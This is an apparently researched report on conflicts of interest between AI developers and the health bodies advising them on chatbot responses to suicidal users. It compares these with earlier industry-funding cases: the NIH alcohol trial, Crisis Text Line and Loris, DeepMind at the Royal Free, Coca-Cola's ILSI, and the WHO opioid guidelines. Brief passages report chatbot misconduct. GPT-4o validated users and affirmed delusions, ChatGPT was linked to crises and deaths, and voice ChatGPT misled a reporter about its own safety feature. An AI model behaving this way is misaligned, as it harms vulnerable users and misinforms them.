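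A hotline number may be exactly what someone in immediate danger needs, but a person who has had suicidal thoughts for years and already knows the number may want help getting through the evening. If the chatbot repeats the number and changes the subject, that person may stop mentioning the thoughts.

It is unclear how often legal caution has made replies worse. Replies seem to have improved with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the month the Raine family sued. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped compare it with GPT-4o, said that GPT-5 gave advice suited to the user's condition, whereas GPT-4o had tended to recommend a crisis line.

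Lawsuits also make it risky for a company to learn about its products' dangers. The attorneys general argue that internal warnings should have alerted OpenAI to such dangers, and they quote the company's admissions about a separate incident involving AI agents. A developer's lawyers might therefore object to studying how often its chatbot fails people in crisis, or to sharing the results with a health body, even if its safety staff want to do both.

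### The cost of human review

Software can scan millions of conversations cheaply, but each case reviewed by a person adds to the cost. OpenAI would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million users a week who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* instead describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

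Privacy, as well as expense, is an argument against review. Some people confide in a chatbot because they think no one else will read the conversation, and they may say less if they expect an employee to read it. A health body would have to weigh that loss against the lives that reviewers might save. Even a developer that wants to avoid the expense can make the privacy argument in good faith.

### The Trusted Contact feature

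In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets ChatGPT users nominate someone for the company to alert if it detects a serious safety risk. Users have to set it up themselves in advance. When NPR looked for the feature in September, its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When the reporter asked the voice version of ChatGPT about the feature, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. It confirmed that the feature existed, but only after she insisted.

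OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice conversations but that the company was working on adding it. OpenAI also said the chatbot "may" suggest the feature to people who are typing and seem to be in serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

The suicide prevention experts NPR interviewed saw some value in the feature. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups had wanted a way to choose a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman of the University of Alabama doubted that people who feel they are a burden could be persuaded by a chatbot to name anyone.

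NPR did not establish why the feature was so hard to find. A question about suicide during sign-up might put off new customers, which would give OpenAI a commercial reason to leave the feature in the settings menu. The company may also just have been slow to finish the feature, which was four months old. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many users have named a contact and testing whether a prompt at sign-up drives people away.

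### The wish to avoid regulation

A developer that hopes to avoid a new law benefits from safeguards that politicians can easily see. A crisis banner is easier to demonstrate at a hearing than a change in how the model behaves after six hours of conversation, so the company may ask a health body for help with the banner first, even if the behavior change would save more lives.

There is little direct evidence that AI developers' business interests have distorted crisis responses. In *OpenAI #14*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays criticism of OpenAI for trying to weaken SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI, but that law is not mainly about users in distress. Legal duties seem to affect what companies look for. Before the crises of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for child exploitation material, as the law required, and for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for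 signs of self-harm.

### When safety is good for business

Harmful replies can be expensive for an AI developer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. In *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances wrote that he had no trust in the company's goodwill but considerable trust in its ability to calculate its own interest. He argued that bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits could make safety a good business model.

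OpenAI has also accepted some commercial cost to make its models safer, but competition can later erode such improvements. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusional thinking more, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI kept the new model, but by mid-October it was preparing to offer friendlier personalities, and Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

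Some safety improvements seem to do little harm to a developer's business. In 2026 OpenAI tested a method that gives the model summaries of earlier safety concerns. By its own measure, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

More use of a chatbot is not always worse for the user. Some people have no one else to talk to, or are awake when everyone they trust is asleep. A fixed limit on session length may protect one user from a deepening delusion but leave another alone during a crisis. A developer that objects to session limits may have a sound clinical argument as well as a financial motive, and a health body would need evidence on both kinds of user to judge that argument.

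### Which advice carries the most conflict

Parker and colleagues rate conflicts of interest as high, moderate or low. For chatbots, this scale works better when applied to individual topics of advice than to whole partnerships. The ratings below are judgments about incentives and could change with a company's business model.

| Conflict | Topic of advice | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
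| High | How agreeable or affectionate the chatbot is | Users may return less to a cooler chatbot |
| High | Session limits and discouraging dependence | Less use, and possibly fewer subscribers |
| High | Publishing data on harm to users | Evidence for lawsuits and new laws |
| Moderate | How early a crisis referral appears | False alarms annoy users, but missed cases can lead to lawsuits |
| Moderate | How much help to give beyond a hotline number | More useful replies, but more legal risk |
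| Moderate | Human review of conversations | Staff costs that rise with every case |
| Moderate | Offering Trusted Contact at sign-up | Some new users may leave |
| Moderate | Which health conversations can carry advertisements | Lost income from each exclusion |
| Low | Correct helpline numbers and clear wording | Almost no cost |
| Low | Refusing to give instructions for suicide | Little lost business and much less legal risk |
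| Low | Recognising explicit statements of suicidal intent | Little effect on ordinary conversations |

A topic's rating can depend on the details of the advice. If the health body wants the AI to end the conversation after giving a helpline number, instead of adding the number below an ordinary reply, it is in effect asking for a session limit.

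## Money, free software and data: how a health body comes to depend on a partner

A health body is most likely to clash with an AI developer over advice that would cost the developer a lot, such as a limit on long sessions. How hard the body pushes for such advice may depend on how much it would lose if the partnership ended. Money, free software and data can all make that loss large, usually gradually and without bribery or bad intent.

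### How a gift turns into dependence

A county health department with too few translators might accept an AI developer's offer of free chatbot access for 200 staff and use it to translate leaflets and outbreak warnings. The gift would fill a gap in the budget and let people read warnings they couldn't read before.

Over the next year, staff build their routines around the software, and the IT team connects it to other systems. When a translator retires, the manager doesn't hire a replacement, and the finance office moves the unused translation money to vaccination clinics. These decisions are all sensible, since paying for work the department no longer needed would waste public money.

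If a licence costs $40 a month, the department would need $96,000 a year to keep all 200 once the free period ends. Giving up the software would also be expensive, because the department would have to hire translators again and retrain everyone else.

Suppose one of the department's doctors then notices that the same company's chatbot gives teenagers poor advice about overdoses. A public warning could protect people far beyond the county, most of whom would never know that the department had helped them. But the department could lose the software, which would hurt it at once. The director can see this risk without any threat from the developer. The director may decide to raise the problem privately or wait for more evidence, and either could be the right choice.

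A health body depends more on a gift the more its work would suffer without it and the longer it would take to replace. The gift's size is a poor guide to this. A grant worth 2 percent of a helpline's budget may create more dependence than one worth 20 percent if the smaller grant pays for the only person who can run the call-routing system.

### The alcohol companies' trial

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, sought industry money itself. One of its institutes, the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), wanted to find out whether a daily drink protects the heart. Many observational studies had found less heart disease among moderate drinkers, but a randomised trial could better separate the effect of alcohol from other differences between drinkers and non-drinkers.

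The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was to recruit 7,800 people over 50 at risk of heart disease, according to NZ Herald. Half would have one drink a day for six years and half would drink no alcohol. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) put NIAAA's planned contribution at $20 million and donations from Anheuser-Busch InBev, Diageo, Heineken and other private donors at $67.7 million. The donations were about two-thirds of the $100 million that press reports usually gave as the total cost.

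The companies' money went through the Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that was supposed to keep donors and researchers apart. But a foundation that handles the payments can do little about what officials have already told the donors, and NIH staff had been talking to the industry since 2013. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) recounted that an internal task force found "early and frequent engagement" that looked like an attempt to win the industry's support. Scientists seeking the money told executives that the trial could supply the level of evidence needed for alcohol to be "recommended as part of a healthy diet", according to the *BMJ* news report *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018).

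The design also suited the sponsors. The trial's main outcome combined several kinds of cardiovascular event into one count but left out heart failure. Healio (2018) quoted a criticism that the trial could therefore "show benefits while missing harms". According to DAIC's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018), NIH also doubted that the trial would properly address other effects of moderate drinking, such as cancer. Cancers may take decades to develop, so six years is a short time to detect them. Both omissions made an unfavourable result less likely, though a heart researcher could defend either one, since every trial has to leave something out. *The emperor has no clothes*, a synthesis of research on the alcohol industry, concluded that the search for company money had itself biased the trial.

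NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered an inquiry in March 2018, within days of press reports about how officials had raised the money. The inquiry concluded that several NIAAA staff appeared to have intentionally biased the framing of the trial's scientific premise in their dealings with industry. According to Scientific American, it also found that NIH staff and outside researchers had skewed the grant review towards particular scientists. An advisory council voted unanimously to end the trial, and NIH did so on 15 June. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* quotes Collins as saying, "So many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked." Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital running the trial, defended its lead investigator's record and promised to review the findings carefully.

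By then the trial had enrolled 105 people and spent $15.8 million, including $11.8 million from the private donations. It produced no findings, so nobody can say whether they would have been wrong. NIH objected that doctors and the public would have had no good reason to believe them.

In this case the pressure began before the institute had received anything. Its officials wanted a trial that would cost several times what the institute would contribute, so they had a reason to describe it in terms that a brewer would like. The European Research Council, a public funder, has since paid for a different trial on much the same question. *Three decades of the Mediterranean diet pyramid* describes how researchers in Spain plan to assign more than 10,000 drinkers to advice either to abstain or to drink moderately, and to follow them for four years. But the public money took years to arrive, and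 the question is still open. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*, the Spanish team's paper, recounts how two official US reports in 2025 reached different conclusions.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit, offers free support by text message from trained volunteers. Its data is unusually sensitive because people write to it when they are in crisis. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member danah boyd (2022) described how a shortage of money led the helpline to share some of that data with a company.

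Donors wanted the helpline to find other income, and government funding for mental health was shrinking. Insurers might have paid, but they mainly wanted data. Other groups offered to buy the data, and the board refused. Large technology companies were sending people in crisis to the helpline and often paying nothing towards the cost of helping them; boyd wrote that "they believed that traffic was a good enough gift."

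Crisis Text Line's founder proposed selling businesses training based on what the helpline's volunteers had learned about calming people down. The board didn't want to distract the helpline from its main work, so it let the founder set up a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai. The helpline kept a significant share in Loris and the right to a seat on its board. Loris got controlled access to conversations from which the helpline had removed identifying details. Some directors hoped that dividends or a sale of the shares would one day pay for crisis support. According to boyd, who voted for the plan, a better reason was that wider training might leave fewer people needing a crisis line at all.

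By August 2021 the company's product had moved some way from that purpose, and Loris was advertising AI that helped customer service agents judge a customer's mood and compose replies. Loris said this ability came from analysing "nearly 200 million messages" at Crisis Text Line, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

The helpline relied on its terms of service for consent. It automatically sent everyone who texted a link to the terms and treated those who carried on as having agreed. But few people read legal terms while thinking about suicide, and anyone who objected might have had to give up the help they came for. On this point boyd agreed with the critics, writing that terms of service are not consent. The privacy group EPIC went further, arguing that using crisis messages for commercial research was wrong however thoroughly the helpline had removed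 identifying details.

After Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data. The helpline said Loris had not accessed any since early 2020. When staff raised wider concerns about the organisation in June 2020, the board had frozen the agreement but put off a final decision until it had a new chief executive. The delay was understandable because the board was dealing with a staff crisis, but it left a contract that most texters knew nothing about in place for another 18 months.

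Three years later, Crisis Text Line's chief executive wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the organisation had made no money from its relationship with Loris (Trujillo, 2025). The helpline had risked its callers' trust in return for income that it never received. In the same letter, Trujillo disclosed having worked at Omidyar Network, which had invested in Loris, and reported never having held shares in Loris. Contentsquare, an analytics business, bought Loris in October 2025 (Contentsquare, 2025). It is unclear how much of Loris's value came from the helpline, because Loris had long been training its software on other businesses' data too.

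### The Royal Free and DeepMind

While the helpline in the Loris case needed money, the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, needed software. Its clinicians approached DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often has few early symptoms. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that alerted a doctor or nurse when a blood test suggested the condition. The app used no AI and relied on a standard NHS formula.

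Under an agreement of 30 September 2015, the Royal Free hospital gave DeepMind about 1.6 million partial patient records. They contained identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. The hospital had paid DeepMind no fees by mid-2017, The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind* reported, and contracts with other hospitals showed the company was working largely for free.

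The hospital shared the records without asking patients, relying on "implied consent for direct care", the principle that lets a hospital send a blood sample to its laboratory without a signed form. The National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital’s sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter from the official who advises on the use of NHS patient data, rejected this argument because staff had only tested a prototype and the records had not yet helped anyone to treat a patient. The letter also criticised the hospital for doing too little to tell patients or let them object, and for skipping a privacy assessment at the start.

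The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), agreed in July 2017 that the hospital had broken the law. The commissioner said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announcement that patients would not have reasonably expected this use of their records. The ICO could have fined the hospital up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. The ruling was against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, but DeepMind accepted some of the blame. It had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had not seen a need to answer to patients. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote, "We got that wrong," in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*.

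The hospital seems to have benefited from the app. Nurses reported that it saved them up to two hours a day, although a year later DeepMind was still waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation. The company gained experience inside the NHS and a product it could offer to other hospitals. According to Royal Free London, the law firm that did the audit found that DeepMind used the records only to provide Streams, on the hospital's instructions. It did not find that DeepMind had used them to train AI or target advertising, as some people had feared.

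Free software also raised questions about later costs and dependence. DeepMind had set up a panel of outside reviewers, paid their costs and let them publish what they liked. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how the company intended to make money. It warned that hospitals getting a cheap service might later face high prices or be unable to leave. The reviewers were encouraged that DeepMind used open technical standards, which make it easier to switch suppliers. They were less sure that DeepMind would keep its promises if its management changed or its parent company instructed it otherwise, and they asked for commitments that would hold in either case.

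Five months later, Google announced it was taking over DeepMind's health team. Six hospital trusts had to decide whether to move their contracts to Google, and only Yeovil, a district hospital in south-west England, declined. It said it didn't need Streams at the time, according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. The Royal Free, whose nurses already relied on the app, signed with Google in September 2019. Two years later, Google decided to shut Streams down while the Royal Free was still using it, according to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. The decision came before any of the high prices the reviewers had feared, but the hospital still had to plan for losing a tool it didn't control.

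Patients got no compensation through the courts. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people whose records the hospital had shared. The High Court threw out the claim because he had no realistic prospect of showing that the companies had misused private information about every one of them. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). When a hospital shares many records at once, each patient's loss may be too small, or the losses too varied, for a joint claim to succeed.

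### What AI developers now give

PULSE, the largest current programme of free software for US health agencies, is more open about its terms than the Royal Free was in 2015. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose 3,000 members include health systems, patient groups and companies, launched it on 16 July 2026. CHAI (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated ten enterprise licences with up to 2,000 seats. Ten public health agencies will test the tools on five tasks, including translation, predicting waves of drug use and retrieving clinical data. The consultancy Accenture will help turn their experience into "playbooks" for other agencies.

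According to CHAI's programme page, OpenAI and Anthropic each provide five of the ten workspaces, and each agency can enrol up to 200 staff free for six months. The agency signs a contract directly with the company providing its workspace, which sets out how the company must protect any patient information it receives. The contract makes it lawful for the agency to share this information but doesn't require it to.

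Some features of PULSE limit dependence. The free period lasts only six months, and CHAI's leadership council chooses the agencies, so a developer can't simply pick those whose favour it wants. None of the five tasks involves advising a developer on how its chatbot should treat people in crisis. But six months is long enough for staff to get used to a tool, and the launch announcement gives no price for keeping it. OpenAI's head of government sales has publicly expressed the hope that the pilots "can guide broader adoption", which is a normal reason for a company to give away software. An agency that joins should probably work out the cost of continuing, and of stopping, before its staff start using the tool.

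Larger sums come as grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave $100 million to the Common Health Coalition for AI tools that help states find patients and bring them back into treatment, according to AONL's *Common Health Coalition receives $100 million Open AI grant*. The first aim is to at least double hepatitis C cure rates in eight states within two years. Curing hepatitis C doesn't hurt OpenAI's business, but the states' health departments could still become reluctant to criticise ChatGPT if they came to rely on the foundation's money to reach patients.

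Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has committed $30 million to helplines. That is about an eighth of the $255 million award for running the 988 line, but a small helpline could depend heavily on its share. That helpline may also have to tell Google that its Gemini chatbot refers people too late, or refers more people than the volunteers can handle.

OpenAI also gives grants for research on AI and mental health. Critics have called this "grantwashing", meaning the use of research funding to improve a company's image. The charge is hard to prove, because a grant made partly for publicity can still pay for honest research. Access to data is a better test of a grant's value. Researchers without OpenAI's data have to study the chatbot from outside, but those who get data from the company may hesitate to publish findings that would end their access.

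ThroughLine, whose directory ChatGPT uses to show people local crisis lines, depends on AI developers differently, as a contractor hired by three of them. Having several customers protects it from the loss of any one, but all three would save money or trouble if it expected less of them. Helplines may rely on ThroughLine's listing to reach people who ask a chatbot for help. ThroughLine would therefore be well placed to notice when referrals fail, but would take some risk by publishing what it noticed.

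There is no public evidence that PULSE, the grants from Google.org and OpenAI, or ThroughLine's contracts have biased anyone's advice or stopped anyone from criticising a developer. PULSE's pilots were not due to begin until autumn 2026, so evidence has had little time to appear. If an agency decided not to publish a warning, outsiders might never find out.

### What refusing help would cost

Many helplines and health agencies would answer that they need the help too much to be so careful. When more people text Crisis Text Line than its volunteers can answer, software ranks the messages so that people in the most physical danger are answered first. The others wait, and the ranking is sometimes wrong. About two-thirds of texters who answer the helpline's survey say they have no access to professional mental health support. A grant that pays for more people to answer texts on a busy night could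 save someone's life, while the harm from dependence may never happen.

This is a strong argument for helpline grants in particular. If a chatbot sends thousands of people to a crisis line, its developer has added to the line's costs, and helping to cover them is closer to paying a bill than making a gift. The complaint boyd made about technology companies was that they sent people to helplines without giving money. A helpline that refused Google.org's money on principle would still have to answer the people Google's products sent to it.

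The argument is weaker when the developer wants something in return, or when the health body starts work that it can't continue alone. Crisis Text Line was short of money when it created Loris, but the arrangement didn't improve its finances and made people trust it less. A developer's grant is also voluntary, so the company can stop paying while its chatbot continues to refer people to the helpline. A mandatory levy on developers would avoid this problem, but few helplines can wait for a legislature to pass one.

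It is easier to use public money to replace software than to replace a night shift. Two large US federal programmes may pay for some AI projects at health agencies, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026). An agency with such a grant could still choose OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would be a paying customer that could compare prices and switch suppliers. Public money can also run out, and a shortage of government funding was part of the reason Crisis Text Line's board looked for a company to start.

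## How industry partners shape the evidence and standards health bodies rely on

A health body that depends on a company may keep quiet about what it knows. A company can also influence what the health body knows by choosing the research question, holding the data, choosing the experts, or hosting the meeting where people draft a standard. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest. The best measurements of the overall effect come from medicine, where most clinical trial reports disclose who paid for them.

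### How much sponsorship changes results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a review by Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical research. It includes 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

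| Finding in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies had favourable results 27 percent more often. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show a difference.

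The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments fairly and reporting all their outcomes, and better at concealing who had received which treatment. A health body that checked only for these standard flaws would miss whatever was producing the favourable results. The company may, for example, have chosen an easy comparison, such as a rival drug at too low a dose. Sponsored studies were also 17 percent less likely to reach conclusions that matched their own results, so some of the bias may come from how people write up a trial.

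The reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" favourable findings, but this kind of comparison cannot fully support that claim. Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, and companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. The search ended in 2015 and covered only drugs and devices, so a health body cannot use the review's figures to decide how far to discount a developer's study of its own chatbot.

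### Choosing the question: Coca-Cola and obesity in China

A company can strongly influence research just by choosing which questions to fund. The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), founded by a Coca-Cola vice-president in 1978, is a nonprofit funded mostly by companies. *The soda industry and anti-obesity policy* (Greenhalgh, 2019) uses 17 years of newsletters from ILSI's China branch, and interviews with 25 obesity specialists and others, to study the branch.

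Chen Chunming set up the branch in 1993 out of frustration with bureaucracy and a lack of research money. Chen, a nutritionist, had led the government academy that later became China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. The government had little interest in chronic disease at the time. By 2003 the branch had defined obesity for Chinese adults and written guidelines on preventing it, which the health ministry issued in its own name. The number of companies supporting the branch, most of them food multinationals, rose from 17 in 1999 to 38 in 2015.

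Greenhalgh found 72 newsletter items about obesity activities and sorted them by emphasis. The table leaves out activities that covered both diet and exercise, or neither.

| Period | All activities | Mainly diet | Mainly exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 0 |
| 2004–2009 | 30 | 12 (40%) | 11 (37%) |
| 2010–2015 | 30 | 7 (23%) | 18 (60%) |

The growth in activities on exercise suited Coca-Cola, which was promoting the idea that any drink can be part of a healthy diet if people are active enough. That growth was statistically significant in the tests reported in Greenhalgh's *Online Supplemental Content* (2019), but the fall in activities on diet was not. The clearest jump came between the first two periods, and Coca-Cola was not the only cause. In 2004, WHO published a global strategy that gave diet and exercise equal weight and invited companies to promote healthy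 lifestyles. Greenhalgh also sorted the activities alone, though the event's title made the category obvious in 92 percent of cases.

The choice of speakers is harder to explain innocently. Twelve foreign experts, not counting a US government economist, spoke at the branch's six international conferences on exercise. Nine worked for Coca-Cola or its research institute, or had funding or institutional ties to Coca-Cola or ILSI. They were well-known scientists, and exercise does matter for health. But Chinese researchers in the audience could easily have concluded that American experts agreed exercise should come first, because almost no speakers argued for taxing soft drinks or restricting advertising to children.

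Most of the Chinese scientists Greenhalgh interviewed saw no conflict of interest. ILSI's leaders believed that its rule against advertising or endorsing products kept the science unbiased. But research that no company wanted to fund mostly didn't happen, and the rule did nothing to change that.

ILSI replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2019) that it had promoted diet as well as exercise, and that the government's campaigns had urged people to eat less salt, oil and sugar. It denied lobbying or making policy recommendations, and cited its rule that at least three companies must fund each project so that none can dominate. The reply is partly right, since the early guidelines did cover diet. But in the same document ILSI described giving "technical support and recommendations" for the ministry's guidelines, which is hard to distinguish from recommending policy. The three-company rule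 is also weak protection when the companies want the same thing, as a soft drink maker, a confectioner and a fast-food chain would if the choice were between an exercise campaign and a sugar tax.

Barry Popkin, a nutrition researcher who has worked in China for decades, told Greenhalgh that ILSI's influence had put the country decades behind on diet. This is his opinion, and Greenhalgh accepts that nobody can measure the influence precisely. China might have been slow to tax soft drinks even without ILSI. An AI developer could have a similar effect by funding many studies of how to word a crisis referral and none of whether long sessions harm users.

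### Holding the data

A sponsor that keeps the data can decide which analyses others can do. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The researchers classed the data as available to others in only five. In the other 404, outsiders had no access or had to get the data another way, such as by requesting it.

Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 93 percent of the trials in which only company employees had analysed the data, compared with 87 percent of the others, but this gap could be due to chance. The trials were among the most cited in medicine, and doctors may cite successes more often than failures.

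Developers have even more control over evidence about chatbots than drug companies have over evidence about drugs. A drug company needs hospitals to run its trials, so doctors outside the company see what happens to patients. But a user's conversation with a chatbot at night may be recorded only on the developer's computers. Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis.

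The developer has good reason not to share such conversations with everyone who asks, because they are among the most private things people write. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes one way to give researchers access, which was raised at a workshop of developers and mental health specialists. A trusted third party would hold sensitive conversations and let researchers study them, so that no single company controlled them. No such body exists yet, and someone would have to decide who pays for it.

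### Choosing the experts

A company can influence public debate by funding experts who already agree with it. The scientists Coca-Cola funded had often treated exercise as the priority in addressing obesity before the company paid them. Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018), in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community*, analysed internal documents about one group of these scientists, the Global Energy Balance Network. Coca-Cola saw the network as a "weapon" to "change the conversation" about obesity, but planned to present it as an "honest broker". Even if the scientists were sincere, they could give the public a false idea of what most of their colleagues thought.

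#### The WHO opioid guidelines

Experts' ties to companies can also ruin a standard that may be partly sound. In 2011 WHO issued guidance on making controlled medicines such as morphine available to patients, and in 2012 a guideline on treating persistent pain in children. In May 2019 US Congress members Katherine Clark, a Democrat, and Hal Rogers, a Republican, published a report accusing the opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma of corrupting both documents.

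A report alleged that Purdue had funded organisations, people and research to influence WHO, according to The Boston Globe's *WHO rescinds opioid guidelines following criticism by Katherine Clark* (2019). It also called some of the safety claims in WHO's opioid guidelines "outright false". Retraction Watch's *WHO formally retracts opioid guidelines that came under fire* (2020) quotes a summary alleging that Purdue's international arm, Mundipharma, paid influential doctors and tried to play down the risk of addiction.

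WHO withdrew both documents in June 2019, within a month of the report, and gave two different explanations. Its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019) cited "an abundance of caution" about perceived conflicts of interest that some of the experts had declared, and added that some of the advice was out of date. Its *Web statement on pain management guidance* gave new scientific evidence as the main reason and said that withdrawing the guidelines would "also address" any conflicts of interest. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *WHO retracts opioid guidance following concerns of pharmaceutical industry influence* (2020) reported that WHO printed the second explanation in its journal in January 2020. WHO did not accept in either version that Purdue had influenced the text.

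In the *Statement from Congresswoman Katherine Clark* (2019), Clark rejected the emphasis on new evidence, arguing that the risks of opioids were already known when WHO published the guidelines. She asked WHO to investigate what had happened and publish its conclusions.

IAHPC, a palliative care association and one of the accused organisations, called the allegations false in its *Message from the Chair and Executive Director* (2019). Its leaders wrote that nobody from the two politicians' offices had contacted them before publishing the report, and that professional associations, foundations and advocacy groups had paid for the guidelines. They also said they had spent years promoting cheap generic morphine, which would be unlikely to help a company that sold expensive branded opioids. They mainly feared that governments would react by restricting pain relief for dying patients, who can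 hardly get any in many poor countries.

The WMA, an international federation of medical associations, also objected to how WHO had acted. It wanted WHO to publish the evidence for withdrawing the guidelines and to disqualify experts with conflicts of interest from writing new ones. So some of WHO's critics and some of the guidelines' defenders made much the same request, that WHO explain its reasons publicly.

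The public statements show that some experts had declared ties, but not that those ties changed any recommendation. Still, WHO had let those experts take part, and after the accusation it did not publicly defend the guidelines as independent. It withdrew them, which removed the good advice along with any bad. A new guideline from WHO (2025) replaced the 2011 guidance, according to ReliefWeb, a UN information service, but only six years after the withdrawal.

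#### OpenAI's council and physician network

In October 2025 OpenAI named eight people to an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, including researchers on child development, digital mental health and the effects of technology on young people. Ars Technica reported that the council had no suicide prevention specialist, although OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. At least one member, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, had studied signs of suicidal thinking in social media posts, but that is different expertise from running a crisis service or treating suicidal patients.

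OpenAI chose the council's members and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions, so the council can advise the company but can't stop it from releasing a product. The announcement gave no details of pay. Even unpaid members would still have secondary interests, since they may value early knowledge of the company's plans or the chance to influence a product with hundreds of millions of users.

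OpenAI's physician network has nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who between them have practised in 60 countries. Those who rated ChatGPT's replies often disagreed, so it matters which clinicians the company chooses. If a third of good clinicians would end a certain kind of conversation early and the rest would continue it, OpenAI could get either answer by choosing whom to ask. There is no public evidence that it has done this. To rule this out, a health body would need to know how OpenAI recruits clinicians for each task and how it handles minority views.

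Some developers seek expertise from existing organisations. Saltz and Leibowicz mention Anthropic's partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The partnership brings in specialists whom the developer didn't select individually, but it could create an institutional conflict of interest if the association comes to depend on it.

### Hosting the meeting

Paying for a meeting can give a company a say in what people discuss there. In 2012 a Coca-Cola research institute gave $100,000 to an international congress on physical activity and public health. In an email quoted in *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers*, Rhona Applebaum, Coca-Cola's chief science and health officer, wrote that the sponsorship "allowed us two panels", but added that the company had no part in designing them beyond suggesting a topic area. Suggesting a topic area can itself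 give a company considerable influence, and emails examined in *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) show the company discussing topics with researchers it sponsored.

#### The 2013 principles for food research

Companies have also helped write the rules for partnerships with industry. *Principles for building public-private partnerships to benefit food safety, nutrition, and health* (Rowe, Alexander and colleagues, 2013) proposed 12 principles for joint research. Its authors included a Kellogg employee, a scientist from the US Department of Agriculture, and Applebaum. They reviewed existing guidelines, looked at four partnerships they considered successful or promising, and interviewed 27 senior people, who spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed to them.

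Some of the principles are sensible. One is that only partners with no financial interest in a research question should set it, which would have helped in China. Another is to limit conflicts of interest by recruiting enough partners to dilute each one's influence, which has the same weakness as ILSI's three-company rule. Nearly all the interviewees had worried about conflicts of interest, and some suggested stricter measures than those in the final list, such as hiding the funders' identity or having a public body interpret the results.

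ILSI's North American branch had commissioned the article, which appeared in ILSI's own journal. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity* (Mialon, Ho and colleagues, 2021) uses internal documents to trace how the project began. In a 2012 letter to ILSI's member companies, Applebaum complained that some people wanted policymakers to ignore industry-funded research, and that government committees were excluding scientists who had done it. Applebaum called for principles on partnerships and on choosing committee members, and asked each company for $10,000.

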